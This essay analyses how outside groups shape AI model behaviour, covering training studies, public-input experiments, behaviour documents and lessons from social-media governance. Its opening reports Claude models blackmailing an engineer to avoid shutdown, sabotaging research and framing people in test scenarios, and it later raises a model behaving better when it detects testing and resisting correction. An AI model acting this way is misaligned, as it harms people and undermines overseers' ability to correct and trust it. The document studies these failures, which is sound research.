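Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models, in invented scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested which training material would stop this. The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 through three kinds of scenario that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and counted how often it did so. Then they trained copies of the model on different material and repeated the tests.

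| Extra training material | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of a model refusing similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

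Training on examples of good conduct without reasons helped only a little. The advice conversations worked as well as a set of examples 28 times their size, although the user faces the dilemma and the model takes no action. The model trained on these conversations also did best on a broader automated check of its behaviour. Models trained on copies of the test scenarios improved on the test but much less elsewhere.

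To make the advice conversations, the researchers cut the constitution into sections and had Claude write a dilemma for each, draft a reply, and then rewrite the reply with the relevant section in view. When they left out the rewriting, misconduct rose to 19 per cent. This removed both the constitution's text and the second draft, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the constitution's wording from the effect of any careful second draft.

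Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) better isolated the effect of a behaviour document. Before the usual fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic texts that discussed such a document. Two models fine-tuned on the same examples of good behaviour could then adopt different values, depending on which document the earlier texts had discussed.

Kutasov and colleagues got a similar benefit from training a model on texts about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and gains of this kind survived later training. But the tests covered blackmail and sabotage, in scenarios that Anthropic wrote, mostly on older and smaller models. None tested whether a model gives a pupil an accurate account of a massacre. If the finding also holds for history, a memorial would do better to explain why denial is false and what harm it does than to send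 a developer a list of forbidden claims.

Lindsey, at the same company, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), published on 3 December 2026. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside the models, and it had been investigating cases in which Claude attacked real people's computer systems. This judgement is compatible with the results from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods carry over much better than others in a handful of tests. Most training could still carry over badly. They also found, worryingly, that after training on the constitution, a model gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and when asked what "you" believed.

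### A constitution from a thousand Americans

The oldest experiment with public input dates from 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public involvement in technology, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The participants, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

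Polis sorts people who vote alike into groups, and it found two. The researchers wanted statements that both groups supported, so they scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. If the groups are the same size, and 95 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other agree with a statement, its overall support is 67.5 per cent and its score is 0.38. A statement that 65 per cent of each group agrees with has less overall support, 65 per cent, but a higher score, 0.42. This method protects the smaller group from being outvoted. It also removes questions that divide the public, such as whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty.

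The resulting constitution had 75 principles and shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own. It put more weight on impartiality and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models in the same way, one on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. On questions that test for stereotypes, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, with the largest gains on disability and physical appearance. The two models showed similar political leanings in their answers to survey questions.

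This is the most direct evidence that outside views can change how a model behaves, because the constitution was the intended difference between the two models. The comparison had only one model per constitution, so chance could explain some of the gap, but it is a good sign that the model trained with outside views improved on disability, a subject the participants had raised. The researchers still had a lot of discretion, since they wrote the first statements that people voted on, removed duplicates and irrelevant contributions, and reworded the rest for training.

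One result reached a commercial product. In *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), Anthropic reported that the experiment had led it to add a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution. The principle is harder to trace further because Anthropic replaced the list of separate principles in 2026 with long explanations of its reasons.

### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to judge answers instead of rules. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, the people and the model agreed about 80 per cent of the time.

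An invented example shows what such a comparison measures. A user asks a chatbot what is wrong with astrology.

| Answer | Participant's rank | Rank by the model applying the Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why the evidence is against astrology | 1 | 2 |
| Does the same and also explains why people value it | 2 | 1 |
| Makes fun of believers | 3 | 3 |
| Declines to answer | 4 | 4 |

A simple way to score the match is to count the pairs of answers that the participant and the model rank in the same order. Four answers make six pairs, and here the two rankings differ on only one, so they agree on 83 per cent. But they differ on which answer is best, and a chatbot's user would see only the top answer. Two random rankings would agree on half the pairs on average, so a score of 80 per cent is only three fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

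An average can hide where people disagree. If a participant and the model ranked everything identically on eight prompts and in reverse order on two, they would also agree on 80 per cent of pairs. In OpenAI's results, disagreements clustered in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Holocaust denial is a conspiracy theory, so a model could move away from what memorials want if the public prefers gentler or harsher criticism of such theories.

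The ranking model was also an imperfect measure of what the Spec requires. OpenAI had previously trained it on human preference data, so part of its agreement with the participants may have come from that training rather than the Spec.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the two sets of rankings closer. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. The researcher's method wouldn't work for a million participants, though, because no researcher could read that many responses.

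OpenAI called some proposals clarifications, because the participants wanted what the Spec already intended but had worded loosely. Others would have changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some proposals, put off others and rejected others on principle or as impractical, and it warned that it was less likely to change the rules with the most authority. The changes it did not adopt included looser rules on political persuasion and erotica. It worried that someone could use the model to target political persuasion at huge numbers of people, and it noted that participants had judged single answers about erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence.

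OpenAI's expert council had the same worries when it opposed the erotica feature in January 2026. The survey participants seem to have been more permissive, so the company had outside support for either course. When outside groups disagree and none has a vote, the company can choose the advice that suits it.

OpenAI's own reviewers made the decisions, weighing the participants' preferences against safety policy, risks the survey couldn't measure and product changes already under way. The participants never saw the final proposals, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may have misread what they wanted. It published the data, so other researchers can draw their own conclusions from the rankings. The survey only included people who could read English, so it left out most people in several of the countries it covered.

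### Anthropic's dialogues and the reminder tool

In 2026 Anthropic tried conversation instead of voting. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes meetings with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The main subject was moral formation, or how people develop good character and keep it under pressure. Anthropic hoped the conversations would influence the values it trains Claude to have, the behaviour it tests and Claude's constitution, without aligning Claude with any one tradition.

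In one session with scholars who combine neuroscience and the study of character, the discussion kept returning to how other people shape moral development. A mentor, for example, can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. Anthropic's staff wondered whether something similar would help a model, so they gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before actions with serious consequences, often noting that it had a conflict of interest. In experiments that built the tool into Claude's decision-making, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several of the company's internal tests.

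The scholars supplied an observation about people, and Anthropic's staff supplied the analogy, the tool and the tests. The scholars' contribution was real, and probably typical for an institution without engineers. But nobody outside the company can tell how large it was, because Anthropic did not name the tests or give figures for the improvement.

Anthropic also hasn't separated the effect of the reminder from the effect of stopping to think. It could do this by giving one group of test runs no tool, another the real tool, and a third a tool that returns a neutral message such as "continue when ready". Suppose Claude misbehaved in 20 per cent of runs without a tool, 14 per cent with the neutral message and 8 per cent with the reminder. Pausing would account for half of the 12-point improvement and the reminder's content for the other half. If the neutral message reduced misbehaviour as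 much as the reminder did, the ethical content would have no effect, and neither would any religious or philosophical wording that a later dialogue added to it.

A tool for ethical reminders may also show the model that someone is testing its ethics. Claude might then behave better in the test than it would with the same tool in real use. Anthropic could check this by putting the tool among many others in ordinary tasks. It promised to share more results "soon", but none seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

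Anthropic plans further meetings with legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions on broader subjects such as work and the distribution of power. Museums and archives might count as civic institutions, though Anthropic hasn't named any.

### The case for human rights law

When Anthropic published the constitution, it hoped that an outside community would criticise such documents. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues did so in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, written for the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on safety at technology companies. They object both to what the constitution contains and to who had a say in it.

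*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks outside reviewers and lists several Claude models as authors. Wimmer and colleagues counted 17 outside commenters. Almost all seemed to be men, all were based in the United States or Europe, and the critics found no human rights experts among them. They describe their findings, which are based on public profiles, as approximate. The absence of human rights experts matters more than the exact proportions, because Anthropic could easily have avoided it.

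Their main complaint about the content is that the constitution uses words such as "safe", "harm" and "ethical" without defining them. They recommend tying these words to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and to the UN Guiding Principles, which set out what companies should do to respect human rights. Countries negotiated these texts, and lawyers have spent decades interpreting them. A memorial or a minority group could then point to an article the company had accepted, instead of appealing to the company's idea of harm. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should also provide a remedy for people they have hurt, which a description of a model's character doesn't require.

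The recommendation has limits. Rights conflict, and the texts don't always specify which should prevail. Germany punishes Holocaust denial and the United States protects it as speech, although both accept the Universal Declaration. Someone would still have to decide how a model bound by the Declaration should answer a denier. Anthropic also tried a version of this in 2023, when its first published constitution took some principles from the Universal Declaration and others from sources as different as Apple's terms of service. But Anthropic chose and paraphrased the principles itself, so drawing on the Declaration gave outsiders no extra power over them.

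Wimmer and colleagues make a stronger point about accountability. The constitution compares Claude to an experienced professional trusted to use judgement. People trust doctors and lawyers partly because they can be sued or lose their licences, and neither can happen to Claude. David Jay, who reviewed the constitution for the Institute, called it "a document about values, but not about governance". It sets out values for Claude but gives outsiders no procedure for contesting or revising them, and a more precise definition of "harm" wouldn't fix that.

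The critics also fear that a model with a stable sense of self will resist correction, which would undermine the constitution's aim of keeping Claude under human oversight. The available evidence suggests otherwise. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about characters who set healthy boundaries and stay calm under criticism, and those models blackmailed people less often when facing shutdown. But Anthropic wrote the stories and designed the tests, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

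### What the October 2026 Model Spec took from outsiders

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the reason is that more capable models take more consequential actions and need judgement when their instructions do not cover a situation. This technical reason came from inside the company, which did not need outsiders to persuade it.

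Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists new guidance on using context, supporting people's own choices and following social norms. Some of the update matches what outsiders had been asking for. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and that critics had increasingly complained about flattering chatbots. The model may take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise be objective, which bears on the political questions where the survey participants and the Spec had disagreed. But as with the Digital Services Act, the changes may have had causes other than outside demand. OpenAI had its own reasons to reduce flattery, which also annoys paying customers.

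In a March 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that many changes to the Spec had come from public feedback, through forms, published criticism and projects such as the 2025 survey. The post doesn't match individual changes to the people who asked for them. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text, but outsiders have no vote at either stage.

Outsiders can at least compare versions of the Model Spec, because OpenAI publishes each one with its date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and welcomed a new section on supporting human oversight. But OpenAI had cut sections that asked the model to love humanity and to be curious, classing them as style guidance, and Mowshowitz thought they were not matters of style. OpenAI had also moved a rule on limiting the side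 effects of the model's actions from the highest level of authority to one that users can override.

These changes show that a place in a behaviour document is insecure. OpenAI can delete or demote a sentence as easily as it added it, without consulting the people who suggested it. In the October update, OpenAI does ask the public where they disagree with the new balance, but the request came after publication.

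### Who sets the agenda, who can refuse and who can check

| Channel | Who set the agenda | Who could refuse | What contributors could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | The organisers wrote the first statements, and participants added over 1,000 | Anthropic | The principles and test results, but not the experimental model |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI chose the prompts and wrote the answers | OpenAI's internal reviewers | The data and later versions of the Spec |
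| Anthropic's dialogues, 2026 | Anthropic chose the groups and the theme | Anthropic | Almost nothing about the reminder tool's results |
| Published criticism | The critics | The developer, by ignoring it | Later versions of the document |

The 2023 experiment gave participants the most control, because they could raise subjects that the organisers had not thought of. In OpenAI's survey, participants could write their own criteria for judging an answer, but they could not complain that a chatbot had invented an atrocity unless OpenAI had included a prompt about atrocities. Critics can raise any subject, but developers have no duty to reply.

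In every case the company could refuse, which matters most when a demand conflicts with its interests. Accepting a principle on disability rights required little sacrifice. No channel has yet tested whether a company would accept a rule that drove away many users or delayed a release.

A developer may change the text without changing the model, so both need checking. Anyone can check the text by reading the new version. For the model, OpenAI has published its own test, Model Spec Evals, which uses a small number of examples to check as many of the Spec's statements as possible. It tests whether a model follows the Spec as OpenAI understands it, but not whether the Spec or the model moved closer to what the public asked for.

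OpenAI's published survey data would allow a better check. Researchers could give a current model the same prompts and ask new participants to rank its answers among the original four. If the survey improved the model, the new answers should rank higher than GPT-4o's did, especially on the topics where OpenAI changed the Spec. Equal improvement on every topic would more likely mean that the model got better in general. A university could run this test without OpenAI's permission, and a group of museums could add prompts about history.

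## How far evidence about platforms applies to AI models

Experiments with public input into AI models are few and recent, so predictions about outside influence have to rely on the much longer record of social media. Since 2023, academics, campaigners and former platform staff have published many articles on what people who want to govern AI should learn from that record. They argue by analogy that because the two technologies are similar, whatever failed with one will probably fail with the other. Such an argument can be wrong about what happened on social media or about how similar the technologies are.

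### What the published lessons rest on

Napoli and Adi (2025), in *On moving fast and breaking things.. again*, blame the failure of social media governance on three missteps: treating innovation as the guiding principle, relying on companies to regulate themselves, and having no dedicated regulator. The EU's voluntary code on hate speech partly supports the claim about self-regulation, since the companies did more when they expected a test and their results slipped after 2020. The claim about a regulator is harder to check because hardly any country had one while the platforms were growing.

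Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, have made the case twice. Their 2024 essay on Schneier on Security, *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, lists five features that made social media harmful and that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in (the difficulty of leaving) and monopoly. It cites some data, such as a Consumer Reports analysis in which more than 2,200 companies tracked each Facebook user's web activity for Facebook. Figures like this are evidence of harm, but they don't show that an earlier law would have prevented it, as the essay's argument requires.

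In the second essay, *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) describe four choices they think Americans got wrong with social media: how to apply existing law to a new technology, whether to protect privacy, whether to tax companies for the costs they impose on the public, and which products to use. The EU made a different choice on privacy, adopting a comprehensive law nearly ten years ago. The same companies still dominate Europe, and European testers still find that platforms leave up much of the hate speech the testers report. The privacy law wasn't meant to fix moderation, but the comparison suggests that getting one choice right does little to fix the others.

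People who work in trust and safety, the company teams that deal with abuse, write mostly from experience. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) draws on a career that included TikTok to argue that companies should put experts on society inside their safety teams, design for safety from the start, disclose problems, prepare for harms they can't foresee and involve the people affected. Vykhrest calls fixing a product after release "exponentially costlier" but gives no figures. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) collected data through design workshops with 33 practitioners from companies and civil society. Blackwell traces the failures of moderation partly to exploitative labour practices, too little investment in safety and the pressure of working on a global scale, and does not list acting too late among the main causes. The workshops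 are good evidence of what experienced people believe.

Some of the writers have a stake in their conclusions. Carozza and Nossel, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board, praise Meta in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (2025) as the only social media company to accept meaningful outside oversight. A former member of Meta's AI safety staff wrote Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, which recommends judging AI answers by the standards of outside experts, the kind of evaluation Forum AI does.

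The most systematic comparison is Appel's *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024). Appel disclosed two research projects with Meta. The paper compares generative AI and social media on 21 features and finds that they match on 12, including recording what users do and learning their preferences. Appel judges that most of the differences are matters of degree and that lessons can therefore carry over. But some features matter more than others, and two of the nine mismatches concern moderation. A platform usually moderates a post after it appears, and the person who posted it can often see that it has gone, whereas an AI developer shapes an answer before anyone reads it, and the user may never find out.

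### Collingridge's dilemma

The most common lesson in this literature is that everyone acted too late. Evins, the former Twitter and Meta official, says that anyone who waits until a technology is everywhere before thinking about safety has "already lost control".

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this idea as a dilemma in 1980, long before social media. Early in a technology's life, when people could still control it, they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

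The two halves have different causes. At first, too few people have used the product for anyone to see what goes wrong. Facebook began as a site for students at selected universities, and nobody could have predicted from it what people would send through the company's messaging app in Myanmar. Later, the product becomes entrenched, in Collingridge's term, as other people come to depend on it. Advertisers plan their budgets around it, charities reach their members through it, and its owners can afford lobbyists.

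Genus and Stirling show that Collingridge mainly recommended choosing technologies that societies can correct cheaply after a mistake, since nobody can foresee all the harms. Such technologies come in small units, need little money up front, leave alternatives available and reveal their errors quickly. Critics should also keep scrutinising established technologies. Many readers instead take the dilemma as a reason to control new technologies in advance, and Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) finds that solution implicit in it. If a museum follows Collingridge's recommendation, the date a technology arrives matters less than how long a mistake takes to find and how much it costs to fix.

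*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, tests the dilemma against about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that it is real but can often be overcome. Regulators began to clean up car exhaust only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, yet they largely caught up, because scientists understood the pollutants and governments had suitable rules. With nuclear power, nobody could calculate the risks well, but a few competent operators ran the plants and almost everyone wanted strict control. Regulators did worse where the harm depended on people's behaviour, as with teenagers' use of smartphones and social media, and where a single name covered many different things, for which the article gives AI as an example.

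Frontier models are a narrower category than AI, and only a few companies build them, so they are a little more like nuclear reactors. But neither those companies nor the governments that regulate them have anything like the agreement that exists on nuclear safety.

### Whether lateness caused the failures

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. The popular version keeps only the assumption about time. Testing that version requires looking for early demands that failed and late ones that succeeded.

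Facebook's response to Holocaust denial was an early failure. According to the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, a campaign group called the JIDF wrote to the company about denial groups in 2008, and the blogger Brian Cuban did the same that November. Facebook, then four years old, left the groups up and wouldn't clarify how it treated laws outside the United States.

After press coverage the following May, Facebook said it would block access to such groups in countries where denial is illegal, such as Germany and Israel, according to J. Weekly's *ADL wants Facebook to bar Holocaust denier groups* (2009). Adweek's *How Should Facebook Deal with Offensive Groups?* reported that it also removed two of the pages. When Holocaust survivors later wrote to ask for a general ban, the company refused, saying that its policies "don't generally prohibit people from making statements about historical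 events", according to The Forward's *Facebook Won’t Ax Holocaust Deniers*. The early warning therefore worked mainly where a law already supported it, and Facebook did not adopt a general ban until 2020.

The table sets that episode beside four others.

| Demand | Age of the product | Power behind the demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British police ask internet providers to act on child abuse images, 1996 | New to most households | Threat of prosecution | A hotline within months |
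| Campaigners ask Facebook to ban Holocaust denial, 2008–09 | 4 to 5 years | Press coverage, and the law in a few countries | Promise to block access in those countries; two pages removed |
| Consumer groups complain about Grok's image generator, August 2025 | New | None | xAI keeps the feature |
| Governments act against the same generator, January 2026 | About 5 months older | Blocks in two countries, official investigations | Restrictions within about three weeks of the scandal |
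| Most US states seek changes to Facebook and Instagram, 2026 | 22 and 16 years | A trial under way | Time limits, age checks and an auditor |

Success was more closely related to the power behind a demand than to its timing. The two Grok rows are the best evidence because they involve the same company and product, and the early request failed while the later one succeeded. In Myanmar, too, activists reported the dangerous messages of 2017 while they were spreading, but they had only personal contacts at Facebook to back them.

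Five of the better documented cases can't settle the matter, and timing and power are not independent. The harm from Grok was mostly a forecast in August, but by January 2026 women had described publicly what its users had done to them. This fits the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on. The first row illustrates the second half, that a technology is hard to control once it is established. A police warning could move internet providers in 1996, when they were small, but by the time the EU drafted the Digital Services Act, technology companies could far outspend their critics on lobbying. Acting late made influence harder to gain, though acting early was not enough to secure it.

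Studies of older hazards also suggest that a timely warning doesn't help if a company earns more by ignoring it. In the case studies behind the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, which cover risks to workers, public health and the environment, people often ignored clear evidence of danger. Le Menestrel and Rode conclude in *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?* that companies often carried on for economic reasons.

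*Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, gives another argument against the claim that regulation of social media came too late. ITIF argues that early rules would have improved social media only if people had agreed on what counted as an improvement, and they still disagree on whether platforms should remove more content or less. It also notes that Congress still can't pass a national privacy law, so it was unlikely to have passed one twenty years ago, when it knew less.

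Section 230 supports ITIF's point that acting early does not necessarily help. The law dates from 1996, eight years before Facebook, and is the main reason schools and families found it so hard to sue platforms. Its supporters credit it with making open discussion online possible. Either way, early rules can become as hard to change as an established product.

An early law can also be temporary. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) presents the EU's AI Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, early enough to prevent harm and flexible enough to leave room for innovation. Six months after the paper appeared, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk systems.

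Power also explains the later losses. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* links the retreat from moderation to Musk's cuts at X, which encouraged Zuckerberg to make smaller ones, and to congressional hearings that attacked companies for discussing removals with the previous administration. A museum that had won safeguards in 2006 would have been just as exposed to a change of platform owner or government.

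In *The Case for Supporting Social Media Data Access*, Scott (2025) argues that governments, funders and civil society groups are wrong to fixate on AI, because the work of regulating platforms is unfinished. A small organisation that rushes to move its only policy officer to AI may lose the progress it has made on social media policy.

### Differences that change which strategies work

Forum AI explains that Facebook's staff can intervene separately in what the site stores, how it ranks posts and what it recommends, but in a chatbot the model does all three at once. A notice to a platform removes one post, while a change to an AI model reaches every user. Priority reporting therefore loses most of its value with AI models, and influence over training becomes more valuable.

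Reports of bad answers can still serve as evidence. Carozza and Nossel want users to be able to object to an answer, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a human. Wu (2026), in *Governing AI Companionship*, thinks notice and takedown can apply to AI companions as far as the technology allows. This approach fits best where users publish characters for others to talk to, because a published character is much like a post.

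Mistakes also do more harm because the effect is wider. If a memorial wrongly persuades a platform to remove a genuine photograph of a liberated camp, one post disappears, but if it leads a developer to train its model to avoid such photographs, no teacher who uses the model can get help with any of them.

Chats are also private, so outsiders can't search them as INACH's members searched public posts. Forum AI recalls that platform staff often caught false stories by how fast people reshared them, but a conversation between one person and a chatbot produces no resharing data for the company to check. Outsiders therefore have to audit models by asking them questions instead of monitoring what users see, and audits can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a model invents an atrocity in one of every 10,000 answers about the Holocaust. A memorial that asks it 1,000 questions has about a 10 per cent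 chance of seeing the fault. If pupils ask a million such questions, about 100 of the answers will contain an invented atrocity. Privacy also makes lawsuits more useful, because a court can order a company to hand over conversations that outsiders can't otherwise see.

Some developers publish documents describing how they intend their models to behave. Outsiders, including auditors and plaintiffs, can check a model against its maker's own standard, and critics can propose changes to it. Platforms' published rules govern what users may post, whereas these documents govern what the company's own product writes. Carozza and Nossel call AI companies' content policies "paper-thin", comparing Meta's three pages on the use of its AI with its roughly 80 pages of rules for posts. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose rules for users are short but whose behaviour documents are long.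 It is fairer to Meta, whose internal policy on romantic conversations between chatbots and children became public through a leak. Where the rules are secret, outsiders have to rely on leaks and lawsuits, as they did with social media.

Schools, museums and governments are also potential customers of AI companies. Facebook earned its money from advertisers, so schools that objected to it had no payment to withhold. Appel notes that the prominent AI companies have leaned towards subscriptions. A school district could make its contract depend on tests of the model's history answers in its pupils' languages, or on a warning before the developer replaces the model. Purchasing is a seventh strategy, which hardly existed with social media.

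Schools have limited influence as customers because, according to Sanders and Schneier, most people who use AI in the United States use free products. A school's contract would cover pupils in class but not at home. If advertising pays for more of the product, as the 2024 essay expected, schools' business will matter less. Sanders and Schneier suggest considering alternatives to the big companies' models, such as Apertus, a public model from Switzerland. A museum can choose one without persuading anyone else, but that won't change anything for visitors who ask a commercial chatbot.

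Some models can be downloaded, and a developer can't correct the copies people already have, so in Collingridge's terms these models are hardly correctable. Carlton and Neikrie, who worked for groups campaigning on social media, warned early in *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media* (2023) that open and leaked models would make AI's harms harder to deal with. Audits, lawsuits and changes to behaviour documents can affect only the next release, so rules that apply before release matter more. An institution's decision about what to put online also matters more, because the text may end up in the training data of both open and closed models.

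Downloadable models have an advantage for institutions that can't get a company's attention. A museum with some technical help can run one on its own computers, adapt it to its collection and refuse any update. An archive can keep a copy as a historical record, which it can't do with a commercial chatbot.

Developers also replace their main models within months. This seems good by Collingridge's test, because each release reopens the design, and an institution that missed one can try to influence the next. Frequent releases help audits and public input if somebody repeats them. They help a single campaign less, because its success may disappear with the model, and a lawsuit may reach trial after the model is gone. A court order or a law can outlast many models because it binds the company.

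Other parts of the business are harder to replace. The 2024 essay predicts that an AI assistant that has learned a user's habits will be hard to give up, much as people stay on Facebook because their friends are there. Sanders and Schneier want regulators to let users take this personal information to a competitor. Without that right, customers could find it harder each year to leave a company, even if its model changed every few months. Institutions would then face the same entrenchment they faced with social media, and a boycott by users would be no easier to organise.

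### Whether more influence means less neutrality

If outside institutions do gain influence over AI models, some people will reasonably object. Hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots about history, religion and politics, and they did not choose the museums, unions or campaign groups that would shape the answers. The censorship objection to trusted flaggers is stronger here, because a flagger's notice affects one post, whose author may notice and complain, whereas users can't notice the absence of an answer that the developer trained the model not to give.

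The evidence gives the objection some support. Appel reports that several studies have found left-leaning answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT, whereas a review of social media found no evidence that platforms had been biased against conservatives. The chatbot findings vary with the wording of the questions, but if models already lean left, advisers who lean the same way would make the bias worse. Well-intended changes to a model can also distort history. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis because Google had tuned it to show a range of people, and it did so even where that was historically false.

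The institutions also disagree with one another. The ADL counts some anti-Zionist statements as antisemitic, and other groups reject that definition. Memorials want more automated screening, and EFF fears it. ITIF asked whose idea of a better world social media rules should serve, and that question applies equally to a model's answers.

*Governing Babel* (Wihbey, 2026) describes how contests between governments and platforms have often damaged human rights and free speech. Many museums and schools depend on public money, so a government that couldn't openly dictate how an AI model describes the past might try to do so through them.

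Defenders of outside influence reply that no model is neutral to begin with. A platform could claim that it only hosted other people's views, but a developer has to decide what its model should write. Forum AI thinks this question is more productive than the old argument over what to remove. On this view, outside influence only adds people to a decision that a company's staff now make alone. Somebody's values will shape the answers, but it doesn't follow that campaign groups would improve them. A company with customers of every opinion has a commercial reason to avoid taking sides that an advocacy group lacks.

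Forum AI proposes that a model's answer should fall within the range that qualified experts would consider reasonable in the context, an idea its writer credits to a colleague, Robbie Goldfarb. For the claim that Anne Frank's diary is a forgery, that range is very narrow, and a memorial that insists that answers stay within it does not restrict anyone's freedom of opinion. On whether anti-Zionism is antisemitic, the range includes opposing views, and the model should explain them. Much depends on who picks the experts, because a government or company could narrow the range by leaving out those it dislikes.

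Another answer is to let users choose. Appel points to Mastodon, a social network of separate servers whose communities set their own moderation rules, and suggests that personalised models might settle similar disputes. This would work well for tone and many matters of opinion but badly for facts, because Holocaust deniers would choose a model that agreed with them and could then show its answers to other people.

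In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2024) argues that regulation should aim for trusted intermediate institutions because the public doesn't trust the companies enough. Museums, schools and archives are obvious candidates, but they could lose the public's trust by privately lobbying AI companies for the answers they prefer. This risk would be much smaller if developers published each request from an outside body, along with their response and the reason for it, so that anyone who disagreed could contest it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes such a record.

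With such a record, the objection would still hold on contested subjects. It is weakest on documented facts, where memorials and archives know more than the developers, and strongest when an advocacy group wants a model to treat the group's own definition as settled.
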